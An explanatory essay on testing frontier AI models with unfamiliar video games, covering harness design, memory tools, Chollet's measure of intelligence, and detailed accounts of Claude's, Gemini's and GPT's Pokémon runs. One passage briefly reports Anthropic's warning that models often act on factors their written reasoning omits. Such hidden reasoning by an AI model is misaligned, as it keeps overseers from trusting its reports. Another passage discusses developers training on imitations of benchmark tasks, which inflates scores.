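# Unfamiliar video games as tests of general competence in frontier AI models

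## What a game can show about general competence

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models learn largely from text, and companies sell them for writing, programming and office work. Since 2025, developers and researchers have also had them play video games, including *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game from 1996, and ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from 2026 that come without instructions. The purpose is to see how a general-purpose model copes with a situation its developers did not prepare it for.

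Games are useful tests of general competence because they can be long and can require discovery. David Hershey, who built the project in which Anthropic's model Claude plays *Pokémon Red*, explains in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he wanted to see how Claude handles work "over a very long period of time". *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), from ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, lists abilities that a question-and-answer test leaves out: exploring to gather information, choosing what to remember, and finding a goal that nobody has stated. A game can take endurance but not much discovery, like a forty-hour game with a famous plot, or discovery but not much endurance, like a five-minute puzzle with unknown rules.

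### The loop and the software around it

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it cannot press buttons itself. To make it play a game, a programmer writes a harness (sometimes called scaffolding), which is software that feeds the model observations, carries out its actions, and may add memory, tools or hints. With a harness, the model becomes an agent, meaning that it acts repeatedly in an environment and sees the results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent more briefly as a language model using "tools in a loop".

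On each turn, the harness captures the screen and sends it to the model as an image or as text. The model reasons in writing, often in a part of its output hidden from the user, and then names an action. The harness presses the button and sends the new screen. Engadget describes Claude writing a paragraph about a wild Zubat and whether it is wise to run away before making a single button press. Claude gets no input between screenshots, so it does not see its character walk. If the character bumps into a tree, the only sign is that the next screenshot looks much like the last one.

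On each turn, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window, which holds a limited amount of text and images. A game of several thousand moves overflows any such window, and even before that, models recall details less accurately as the window fills. The model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it plays, so a discovery from turn 12 is available on turn 400 only if something keeps it in the window or brings it back.

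In a hypothetical puzzle game, a blue lever opens a gate for exactly three moves. On turn 12, the model pulls the lever, sees the gate close too soon, and works out in its private reasoning that it should first push a crate nearer to the gate. A setting called retained reasoning keeps this reasoning available on later turns. Without it, the model on turn 13 can see that it pulled the lever and the gate closed, but has to work out the explanation again.

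By turn 400 the record no longer fits in the context window. The harness can drop the oldest turns, including the lever episode, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) calls rolling truncation. Or it can use compaction, which summarises the older context instead of deleting it, so the model continues playing from a summary with a line such as "blue lever: gate open three moves". But Anthropic warns that an aggressive summary can omit a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. Suppose, finally, that the game came out in June and the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, is in March. The model is then unlikely to have read about the lever in a walkthrough.

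Many harnesses also give the model files to write in. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reproduces notes that Claude Opus 4.6 made during a Pokémon game, including one that a basement wall is solid from column 9 to column 28. A human player would hardly bother to write that down, but the model needs to because it loses its memory every few hundred moves.

The parts of a harness vary a lot in how much human help they give the model. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) compares Pokémon-playing systems on five points: how the system represents the state of the game, its tools, its memory, the feedback it gets, and any fine-tuning, which is extra training of the model itself and so not strictly part of the harness. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about any particular game. A route-finding tool, which Karten and colleagues include in their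 own system, does a job that people do by looking at the map. Data from the game's memory spares the model from having to work out what the pixels mean, the difficulty that Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, puts first in NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge*.

So there is no neutral harness, and ARC Prize now tests with two. Its standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. Its provider adapter uses a company's own features for retained reasoning and compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness is for comparing models under equal conditions, and the provider adapter is for measuring how well one model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

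### Systems that practised one game

Earlier game-playing AI worked on another principle. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks at DeepMind on seven games for the Atari 2600 console. The program got the screen image, changes in the score, a signal when the game ended and the list of possible actions, and nothing else. For a screen *s* and each possible action *a*, the network estimated Q(*s*, *a*), the total future score. Training nudged that estimate towards

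*r* + γ max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the next screen, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less. At first the program acted at random. Over a million frames it shifted to taking the action with the highest estimate about nine times in ten, and after ten million frames it played better than an expert human on three of the seven games.

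The same network design and settings worked for all seven Atari games, so the method was general. But the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network that had learned one game could not play another well.

Later systems practised longer. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trained only on Go, using records of human games and games against itself. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at *Dota 2*, a battle game for two teams of five, in April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of training in which the system played 80% of its games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It worked from about 16,000 data values per observation instead of the picture on the screen. It could play 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and hand-written scripts bought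 its items. Whenever the publisher changed the game, the team adapted the existing network and continued training it, because training a new one each time would have taken too much time and money.

A general model playing a game for the first time has had no such practice. It must rely on what it learned from text, images and training on other tasks, and learn the rest while playing.

### Skill and the learning of skill

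François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, thought the Go and *Dota 2* systems resulted from a mistake in how the field measured progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separates skill at a task from efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argues that skill alone is weak evidence of a system's ability to generalise, because developers can increase it as much as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data.

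Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it has before learning starts), its experience (what it has practised on) and the generalisation difficulty (how far the test departs from that practice). By this definition, two *Dota 2* players of equal strength differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a few years of practice and the other needed 45,000, the figure Chollet cites for OpenAI Five.

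Chollet also grades generalisation by how far it reaches. Local generalisation means handling new instances of a known task, as a chess program does in a new position. Broad generalisation means handling a wide category of tasks without further help from the developers. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

A team might train a system on levels 1 to 50 of a game and test it on levels 51 to 60, which the team has already played. The test levels are new to the system, but its developers may have built part of the solution into its design. Chollet therefore asks for what he calls developer-aware generalisation, which is success in situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. He proposed using game contests to test for this by having systems play variants of the games they had not seen. ARC Prize has included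 the idea in its definition of artificial general intelligence, which requires a system to adapt to problems its creators did not anticipate.

Outsiders cannot calculate a frontier model's efficiency in Chollet's full sense, because the calculation includes experience and companies do not publish a full account of what their models trained on. Human players also bring unmeasured experience, often years of it with other video games. Researchers have settled for choosing a game that ought to be new and comparing how many actions the model and a person need. ARC Prize counts only a player's first run, because a second run would partly measure memory of the first. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) proposes looking beyond a score to how efficiently a player builds an internal picture of how the game works, and how that picture changes with play.

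### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

All of this depends on the game being new to the model, which can mean that the model was never trained by playing it, that its training data contained no text about it, or that its training included no similar games.

A model can know a lot about a game from text without being trained to play it, as *Pokémon Red* shows. According to Engadget, Claude had no training in playing the game, but knew the name of each gym leader (the bosses of the game) and the order in which the player must beat them. Karten and colleagues write that models can also learn types of moves, damage formulas and rankings of competitive strength from text. The notes that Claude Opus 4.6 kept show signs of such reading, since one entry begins "Gen 1 Bag Limit". "Gen 1" is a name that fans gave the first generation of Pokémon games after later ones came out, and it does not appear in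 the game itself.

Karten and colleagues still consider Pokémon a fair test of generalisation because, they argue, turning such knowledge into a long series of good decisions is very different from recalling it. This is convincing for navigation and tactics, since knowing that the water gym comes after the rock gym doesn't help a player get through a cave. But a player who knows the order of the gyms also knows what to aim for next, and working that out is a large part of the problem in an unknown game. Pokémon is therefore better evidence that a model can carry out a long plan than that it can discover what the plan should be.

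What a model has read can also mislead it. In the original Pokémon games, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink. In the remakes, *FireRed* and *LeafGreen*, the drink must be a special item called TEA. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how Gemini, playing the original, spent many hours looking for the TEA, which does not exist there. For a second run, the model was instructed to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew. The report acknowledges that this may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge. The second run was a better test of play without prior knowledge, but the model still had that knowledge and could have drawn on it despite the instruction.

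A release date after the knowledge cutoff is a firmer safeguard against walkthroughs in the training data, but it doesn't rule out material the studio published in advance or knowledge of similar games. OpenAI mentions *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the knowledge cutoff of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, but the first *Slay the Spire* had been out for years, and players had written about it at length. To address this problem, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, requires every game to be novel with respect to existing video games. However, any grid puzzle will still resemble other grid puzzles to some degree.

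### Where a good score can come from

A model can do well at a supposedly new game for several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same run. The success may be transfer, meaning that it comes from general abilities the model learned on other tasks, such as testing one guess at a time or keeping track of a half-finished plan. This explanation has the widest consequences, because one would expect the same abilities to help outside games. The harness may have done the hard part, by finding the routes or reading the map. The model may have memorised what to do from a guide. Or it may have had targeted training, which is training on a test's own tasks or on close imitations of them.

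The harness's effect is the easiest to check, because anyone with access to the model can rerun it with different software and compare the results. The effect of memorised knowledge is harder to check, but using a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff excludes most of it.

Targeted training is the most troublesome problem. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple way to do it for puzzles whose answers a program can check. A developer has a model generate tasks in the style of the test and solve them, verifies the solutions, trains on the reasoning that led to them, and repeats the process for up to millions of tasks. Keeping the test games private prevents training on those exact games, but not on imitations, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Even if developers disclosed all of it, people could still disagree about how general the model's skill is. If a model practises on ten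 thousand generated grid puzzles and then solves a new one, it has learned something that carries over to new grid puzzles, but solving another grid puzzle does not show whether that learning carries over to anything else.

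## Claude's attempts at Pokémon Red, 2025 to 2026

David Hershey's job at Anthropic was to help client companies build agents. He began the Pokémon project on the side around June 2024, when the company released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and returned to it with each major new model. According to Engadget, the project was partly inspired by Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 live stream in which 1.16 million people steered a single game of *Pokémon Red* by typing commands into the chat. Hershey told Engadget that in the early days it was a big deal when Claude got out of the hero's house and found Professor Oak, the character who hands out the first Pokémon.

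In *Pokémon Red*, the player walks around a map of square tiles seen from above, catches creatures and uses them to fight other trainers' creatures. To finish the game, the player must earn a badge from each of eight gym leaders, get through a cave called Victory Road, and then beat four expert trainers (the Elite Four) and the player's rival, Blue. According to Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All*, Claude was good at the battles and at anything in text, but had far more trouble with the caves, mazes and office buildings in between.

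The first public results came with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025), Claude 3.0 Sonnet had never left the house where the story begins, while the new model beat three gym leaders. That week the company also opened a public Twitch stream of 3.7 Sonnet playing. Hershey told The Information that he did not expect it to finish. He was especially worried about the Safari Zone, a park the player must cross in a limited number of steps, because Claude was bad at finding efficient routes. A month later, Coombes reported in *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* that the model was still wandering around Mt. Moon, the first big cave. By then its best Pokémon had reached level 39, much higher than the cave requires.

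### What the harness supplied

*Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog analysis of the first stream, gives the fullest description of the early harness. After each action, the harness gave Claude a screenshot and text read from the game's memory. The text listed the character's location and coordinates, the badges and items collected, and each Pokémon's health and moves. An overlay marked the tiles the character could walk on. Hershey added the memory reading because Claude so often misread the screenshot. Anthropic's coding agent did much of the programming for him.

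Claude had a tool for pressing buttons, one at a time or in sequence. It also had a navigator, which took the coordinates of a tile on the current screen, found the shortest path there and pressed the buttons to follow it. The navigator could get Claude around a corner, but it couldn't plot a route through a cave because most of a cave is off the screen.

With a third tool, Claude edited its knowledge base, a set of notes under headings such as current objectives and inventory. The harness included these notes in every prompt. When the conversation passed a set number of turns, the harness compacted it into a summary that Claude wrote. A second language model, which viewers called Critic Claude, then checked the notes for contradictions and gaps. In later versions, the notes were files in a folder. Anthropic described the standing instructions as mostly tips on using the tools, plus a few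 reminders, such as not to trust what it remembered about the game.

Hershey let Claude decide where to go and what to try. Giving it a written route would only have tested whether it follows instructions, which he already knew it does. Claude also had to work out a good deal from the picture, because the overlay showed which tiles were walkable but not what was on them. In Victory Road, for example, the switches the player has to find are walkable tiles like any other.

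### From three badges to the end of the game

In the run Anthropic published, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 35,000 steps to win its three badges. A step is one cycle of observation, reasoning and action, and may include several button presses. *Claude Plays Pokemon* puts these steps at roughly 140 hours, whereas an average person finishes the whole game in about 26.

The streamed games varied a lot. In the second, Claude spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave. In the third, it got out of the cave by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, because the game then sends the player back to a Pokémon Center, a kind of hospital. It then deleted all its notes on Mt. Moon because it wrongly believed it had crossed the cave. One of the more promising games ended in a loop because Claude did not realise that it had to talk to a character called Bill.

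The next four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5) played the early game faster but got no further in the story. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, a December 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they got stuck at the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader, and in the Team Rocket Hideout, a gang's base with arrow tiles that send the player sliding across the floor. That post and its 2026 sequel, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, are the main record of the later runs. Julian Bradshaw edited both posts, and a friend of his who had watched much of the stream wrote most of them.

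Claude Opus 4.5 slowly got past both obstacles. A small tree blocks the way into Erika's gym, and the player has to remove it with a move called Cut. Claude spent four days, or about 8,000 steps, circling the building. It had identified Cut as relevant to getting in, and tried to use it on the roof. Eventually it gave up and did the Team Rocket Hideout first, which the game allows. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately.

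Opus 4.5 reached Silph Co., an office tower, after about 29,000 steps and spent just over 50,000 more inside. The player needs a Card Key to continue, and it lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way part of the building. Claude searched the floors repeatedly for weeks and ignored the key the few times it came near. It eventually picked the key up, though viewers could not tell why.

The Safari Zone, which Hershey had feared, took only about 8,000 steps, but Cinnabar Mansion took 112,000. Switches in the mansion open and close barriers, and Claude could not connect the switches it pressed with the barriers that moved. It kept writing mistaken conclusions into its notes. After finding the key, it went on to Victory Road, where the player must push boulders onto floor switches, and made little progress. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and the stream started a new game.

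Opus 4.5 took about 199,000 steps to get through the mansion, while Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000. Some of that improvement may come from better notes. When Anthropic compared two models' memory folders after 14,000 steps, Sonnet 3.5 had got no further than the second town and had filled its folder with 31 files, two of them almost identical notes on caterpillar Pokémon. Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into directories and had earned three badges.

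Opus 4.6 was stuck in Victory Road for months. It solved the first boulder puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. The later puzzles had more tiles to try, and Claude began to doubt that there was a switch at all.

Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, a year after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished the sister game *Pokémon Blue* using a harness that gave it more help. Opus 4.7 solved the boulder puzzles of Victory Road, though not quickly. At the end it lost a close match to the rival character, Blue, then stocked up on healing items and won on a later attempt.

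### Why Claude got stuck

The failures involved vision, memory, spatial reasoning and strategy, and most of the long delays involved more than one of these.

Vision was the most obvious weakness at first. At the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models had trouble telling where the three starting Pokémon were on Professor Oak's table, and sometimes took the wrong one. Claude also mistook its own character for somebody else. *Research Notes*, an independent test of Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on *Pokémon Red*, called all three models' vision in the game "Bad. Really Bad."

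Opus 4.5 could recognise doors and important buildings as soon as they came on screen, but it missed things when it was focused on something else. In the Team Rocket Hideout, the only way forward was over two arrow tiles to Claude's left, while its goal lay to the right. Claude stood there dozens of times and noticed the arrows fewer than five times. While looking for the elevator, it also mistook a grey wall for one. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* suggests that the model's attention mechanism, which weighs how much each part of the input matters, screens out whatever looks irrelevant to the current goal. This would fit the behaviour, but it is a guess based on watching the stream, and no one tested it by examining the network.

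Claude's memory failures were often worse than forgetting, because it treated its notes as facts, and a wrong assumption in them could delay it for days. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote notes diligently but rarely seemed to read them. Opus 4.5 did read them, so good notes helped it more and bad ones did more damage. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, it left behind an item that it would later have to trade for Strength, the move that pushes boulders. Much later, it used its notes to go straight back there. In Cinnabar Mansion, however, its notes were full of errors.

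Spatial reasoning improved more slowly. Trainers start a fight when the player walks in front of them, but Opus 4.5 treated these fights as random. Opus 4.7 understood the rule and could walk around the trainers. But in one Victory Road puzzle, it took nearly a day to realise that it should keep pushing the boulder left, even though it knew from its notes and a saved screenshot that the switch was in that direction.

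The strategic failures look strangest to a human player. One viewer remarked that Claude would take a step, think for a long time and step back, whereas a bored person would walk as far as possible in every direction and try everything. Another said Claude spent days looking for an entrance 30 tiles to the right without ever walking more than 20 tiles that way.

Claude's trouble with the Card Key was partly a failure of this kind. Opus 4.5 tended to overlook the key or mistake it for an unimportant character. It was also convinced that items on the ground were worthless and that what it needed was not among them. Because the harness put small text labels on such objects identifying them as items or characters, Claude did not depend on the pixels alone, and its false belief about what to look for probably did as much harm as its poor visual perception.

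Later versions of Claude spent less time stuck in loops. Hershey said in 2025 that earlier models would stay stuck on a wrong guess more or less forever, while 3.7 Sonnet abandoned it after some hours. Opus 4.5 was quicker to notice the same events recurring in its context window. Opus 4.7 gave up sooner still, which caused problems of its own. When it struggled in Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, it left to fetch Flash, a move that lights up caves for human players but that Claude didn't need, because the overlay already marked the walkable tiles. Viewers also saw it go back and forth between dungeons that it could have solved one at a time.

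Observers disagree about whether earlier models could see the Victory Road switch. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* says that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could not, and that better vision let Opus 4.7 finish. A viewer who commented on the post disputes this, saying that Opus 4.6 did notice that one tile looked different and sometimes wrote that it might be a switch. More often, according to the viewer, it dismissed the tile as floor decoration or mistook it for an item, which it had little interest in. It once made a note of what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its files. The viewer adds that it seldom thought to find the right tile before it started pushing boulders.

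The commenter therefore considers this mainly a failure of reasoning and strategy, with some weakness in visual memory. If the recollection is accurate, Opus 4.6 saw the switch at least some of the time, but perhaps not reliably enough to plan around it. The only evidence of what Claude saw is its written reasoning, and Anthropic warned in 2025 that models often act on factors their written reasoning does not mention. Opus 4.7's win doesn't show whether vision or reasoning was the main obstacle either, because that model both saw better and changed tactics more readily within a puzzle. Labelling the switch for Opus 4.6 would have been a direct test. If the puzzles had then become easy, that would have shown that vision was the main obstacle.

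### What changed in the harness for Opus 4.7

Hershey gave Opus 4.7 two new tools. One let it select and enlarge part of the screen. Zooming is known to help language models pick up details, even though it adds no information to the picture. The other tool let Claude save whole or partial screenshots and look at them again later.

The zoom was very likely meant for Victory Road, where the two previous models had stalled, but Opus 4.7 could see the switches there without it. Zooming did help it see which way the arrows pointed in the Team Rocket Hideout. The saved screenshots helped with small things. In Cerulean City, Claude walked past the Pokémon Center because it had a blue roof, which Claude associated with shops, and later used a screenshot to work out which building was the Center. According to the same post, the screenshots made some difference but did not determine how the run went.

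The third change let Claude queue longer sequences of button presses in a single step and press A several times in a row in conversations and menus. It attracted less attention but may have mattered more. One viewer thought it helped the run more than the zoom tool did. Claude could escape wild Pokémon in fewer steps, so the constant interruptions in Victory Road took up less of its context window.

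Other changes had weakened the harness. It no longer included Critic Claude, which had checked the main model's behaviour and tried to get it unstuck. Hints that had helped Claude interpret the graphics were also gone, along with some general advice in the instructions. Hershey had also lifted the limits on notes and button presses that had guarded against mistakes. Opus 4.7 therefore had less supervision than 3.7 Sonnet, though it had better tools.

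The harness had changed for earlier models too. Levine, a commenter on LessWrong, quoted part of the project's list of changes for Opus 4.5. Hershey marked the sliding tiles as not navigable, so the navigator would no longer route Claude over them. He also made the harness wait until the character stopped sliding before taking the next screenshot, and added support for Surf, the move for crossing water.

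The two changes to the sliding tiles affected the Team Rocket Hideout, where earlier models had stalled. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the harness as consistently simple, but acknowledges that the changes made the hideout easier, though far from trivial. The harness therefore deserves part of the credit for Opus 4.5 getting through. The new marking may also have done some harm, because it labeled the arrows Claude needed to step on the same way as obstacles. Opus 4.5 spent about 9,000 steps failing to take those arrows.

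### What step counts leave out

The number of steps is the most widely quoted measure of these runs, but it is a rough one. A model that presses "up" five times in five steps makes the same moves as one that queues all five presses in a single step, but uses five times as many steps. The Opus 4.7 run had longer button sequences, so a step in it could cover more of the game than a step in the Opus 4.6 run. One commenter on *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* suspects that Opus 4.7 needed more button presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

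A long sequence of button presses saves steps only if the model can predict what will happen before it sees the next screen. The same commenter points out that older models might have used the extra freedom to make more mistakes. If so, the longer sequences helped Opus 4.7 partly because it was a better player, and counting either steps or presses can't separate the effect of its skill from the effect of the longer sequences.

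The number of steps a given stage took is also hard to determine, because the game does not fix the order of many milestones and Opus 4.7 often entered a dungeon, left to do something else and came back later. A chart with one steadily rising line per model does not show these detours.

Luck may also have played a part. Dig is a move that takes the player straight out of a cave, and earlier Claude models had often used it when confused, losing hours of progress. When Opus 4.7 got the item that teaches Dig, none of its six Pokémon could learn the move, and it later threw the item away to make room. Some viewers consider this an important piece of luck. Another thinks Dig would only have wasted time, because Opus 4.7 had good notes on the boulder puzzles and re-solved them efficiently when it had to. One completed game is not enough to tell how much such accidents matter.

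Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because developers used different Pokémon games as well as different harnesses. Karten and colleagues concluded that this made it impossible to compare the public runs meaningfully. When they ran five models through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald* with the same harness, the ranking still depended on the measure. Gemini 3 Flash finished in the least time but used more actions than Gemini 3 Pro.

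Several readers asked whether anyone had tried the obvious check of running an older Claude model with the new harness. The reply was that *Pokémon Red* takes too long and costs too much to serve as a rigorous benchmark, so nobody knows how the earlier models would have done. In 2025, *Research Notes* put the cost of 50,000 steps at about $1,500. At that price, repeating Opus 4.5's first 199,000 steps, which took it through Cinnabar Mansion, would cost about $6,000. The model needed 300-odd hours for its first 48,854 steps, and at that pace the repeat would take more than seven weeks of continuous play.

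Hershey had free use of Claude, so time was probably the bigger obstacle for him. But the harness changes could be tested without a full game. One reader suggested using a simpler task. Another option is to load a saved game at the entrance to Victory Road and give Opus 4.6 the new tools. If it solved the puzzles, the harness would deserve much of the credit for the win.

### Many small gains, or training for the game?

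Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model to finish the game, but the people who watched most closely did not see a leap in ability. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, it was somewhat better than its predecessors at several things and worse at a few, and its improved vision happened to remove the last obstacle.

This is plausible because a player who cannot pass one of the game's compulsory obstacles never finishes. A model may get much better at everything else and still stop in the same place. Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for example, both stalled in Victory Road, so a list of milestones shows almost no progress between them, but 4.6 got there in less than a sixth of the steps. Opus 4.7 won after what appeared to be a smaller improvement in play. Hershey had foreseen something like this in April 2025, when he told Engadget that a "tiny set of skills" might be enough for Claude to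 beat the game, and that the game would then be less interesting as a benchmark.

Changes to the harness make it hard to say exactly how much the model itself improved, but the gain from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7 is too large to be explained by zooming and longer button sequences. Opus 4.5 had neither, as far as the records show, and still played far beyond the point where 3.7 Sonnet stopped. Opus 4.7 also played without the critic and many of the hints.

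Some readers suspected another cause. One asked whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon, since the stream had become famous and companies have an incentive to train for tests people will use to judge their models. Another replied that Anthropic would presumably have done so earlier, and that the improvement looked like the previous ones. In a similar discussion in December 2025, someone had argued that a company determined to win would be unlikely to keep its harness limited, as Anthropic did even after Google's and OpenAI's models had finished Pokémon games. Hershey's assurance that Claude hadn't been trained to play the game dates from the time of 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't cover the model that won.

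The errors Opus 4.7 made are better evidence than these arguments about motive. It mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, could not work out how to use the Card Key on it, and left. It also had to find out which building in Cerulean City was the Pokémon Center. A model that had practised *Pokémon Red* at length would probably not make such mistakes. Every version knew the plot in general terms from its training text, but that knowledge would not prevent them. Practice on other games, or on reading pixel graphics in general, is harder to rule out, and it could have produced the improvement in vision that got Claude through Victory Road.

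## How Gemini and GPT finished Pokémon, and what their harnesses supplied

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* on 2 May 2025, a year before Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*. Joel Zhang, a software engineer with no ties to Google, ran the project on a stream called Gemini Plays Pokémon, which he had started five weeks before Gemini finished the game. He chose *Blue* because Claude was already playing *Red* and because *Blue* was the first Pokémon game he had played.

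Viewers compared the two streams from the start. When *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon* appeared on LessWrong that spring, Gemini had got much further in about 68,000 steps than Claude had in about 215,000. But neither model could read the game's screens well, and Gemini's harness made up for this by supplying more detailed text. Zhang did not want people to treat the streams as a benchmark. On his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he says he thought Claude's harness had many shortcomings and wanted to see how far Gemini could get with the right tools.

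### Which run each figure describes

Zhang's first game was a development run in which he changed the harness as difficulties arose, and Gemini took 813 hours to finish. On 22 May he started a new game with a finished harness that he did not change, and Gemini took 406.5 hours. Karten and colleagues, like many others, write that Gemini completed *Blue* in 406 hours, but that is the time for the later game, not for the famous finish on 2 May.

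As well as changing the harness between the two runs, Zhang switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it to play as a newcomer. The model did much better in places. According to *Gemini 2.5*, it needed 17 attempts to collect two compulsory moves from the Safari Zone in the development run and 5 in the later one. Nobody reran the old version of the model with the finished harness, so the halved time cannot be attributed to any one change.

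GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in August 2025. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that the run took 6,470 steps and about seven days, against 18,184 steps and more than 15 days for OpenAI's earlier model o3. Each step seems to be one round of the model looking at the screen, reasoning and pressing buttons, though the article takes it for a step that the character walks. The run averaged about a minute and a half per step, which is far too long for a footstep but about right for such a round. A full game also takes many more than 6,470 button presses, so GPT-5 must often have made several in one step.

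| Run | Game | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, development run | *Blue* | about 106,500 | 813 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finished harness | *Blue* | 36,801 | 406.5 hours |
| o3 | *Red* | 18,184 | over 15 days |
| GPT-5 | *Red* | 6,470 | about 7 days |
| GPT-5.1 | *Crystal* | 9,454 | 108 hours |

GPT-5 used about a sixth of the steps that Gemini needed with the finished harness, but about two-fifths of the time, so its lead looks much larger when measured in steps. GPT-5 also trained one very strong Pokémon and neglected the other five, which requires fewer decisions.

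TechRadar does not describe GPT-5's harness. People who followed the later *Crystal* run called GPT-5.1's harness fairly minimal, though they also credited a good minimap and good prompts. Zhang documented his harness in much more detail, enough to examine what each part did for the model.

### The Gemini harness, piece by piece

The most important part of the harness read data from the game's memory and passed it to Gemini as text, including the character's position, the state of its Pokémon and the layout of the map. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on tests with real-world images but could make little direct use of Game Boy graphics. When Zhang removed the screenshots for one stretch of the game, Gemini played about as well as before. The test was informal and covered only part of the game, but it suggests that Gemini relied on the harness for nearly all of its visual information.

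Gemini's harness also drew a grid over the screenshot and labelled each tile by type, such as water, grass, an arrow tile or a tree that the player can cut down. It also marked doors and other exits. Claude's harness gave less detail. It marked which tiles were walkable and, in the Opus 4.5 run, labelled items and characters. Gemini's extra labels covered some of the obstacles that delayed Claude, such as the small tree at Erika's gym.

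The labels meant Gemini did not have to recognise objects such as trees, but it still had to plan what to do about them. To cut down a tree in the development run, it had to complete the events on a ship to obtain the move Cut, work out which Pokémon could learn it, catch a Bellsprout, add it to the team and teach it the move.

The harness gave Gemini a minimap, so the model did not have to remember where it had been. Whenever Gemini came across a new tile, the harness added it to a text map, along with a count of how often the character had been there, and left unexplored areas blank. Zhang calls it a matter of opinion whether this is cheating. He does not think it is, because people build mental maps as they play and language models could not yet do so. That is a good reason to include a minimap if the aim is to finish the game, but a run that uses one cannot test whether the model can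 keep track of where it has been.

The map probably also helped with exploration, since its blank areas showed Gemini where it had not looked and the prompt told it to explore. After the victory in May, the stream kept running and Gemini got lost in Mt. Moon, a cave it had already crossed. One viewer attributed this to the map no longer having any blank areas to draw Gemini towards the exit.

For long routes, Gemini could call Pathfinder, another instance of Gemini with its own instructions. Pathfinder worked through a search algorithm in writing, without running code, for example by listing every tile one move away, then every tile two moves away, until it reached the goal. It found routes of up to 50 moves, and in extreme cases 150, and solved the arrow-tile mazes of the Team Rocket Hideout on the first attempt.

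Gemini deserves most of the credit for these routes because it did the search itself, using a map and a separate context for pathfinding that the harness supplied. When Zhang put the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same harness, it often failed to find even simpler paths. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* adds that Gemini decided for itself when to call a helper, which suggests that it could tell a hard situation from a routine one. Claude's navigator did the search for it, but only within the current screen, so Claude, unlike Gemini, had to break long routes into pieces.

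The other helper, Boulder Puzzle Strategist, is harder to defend as a general tool. Gemini had solved two of the four boulder puzzles in Victory Road by itself and was making slow progress on the rest when Zhang added it. The helper's prompt explained how boulders move, what the player has to achieve and how to check a solution, so the helper only had to find the moves. In the same cave, Claude Opus 4.6 came to doubt that there was a switch. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of both helpers' prompts, but Zhang recognized that the model needed the helpers.

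A third instance of Gemini, called Guidance Gemini, reviewed the player's last 100 actions every 25 turns, pointed out mistakes and suggested what to do next. Zhang gave it no published guide, so its suggestions came from the model's training data and were often wrong. It helped detect when the player was stuck, but it could also reinforce a false belief. Once an error had also got into the goals and summaries, Gemini could take a very long time to get rid of it.

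Zhang says he gave only one specific hint during the development run, when he told Gemini to talk to a Team Rocket member twice to get a key. Other changes were more general, but some came close to advice on particular routes. One instruction reminded Gemini to use Surf if a long journey crossed water.

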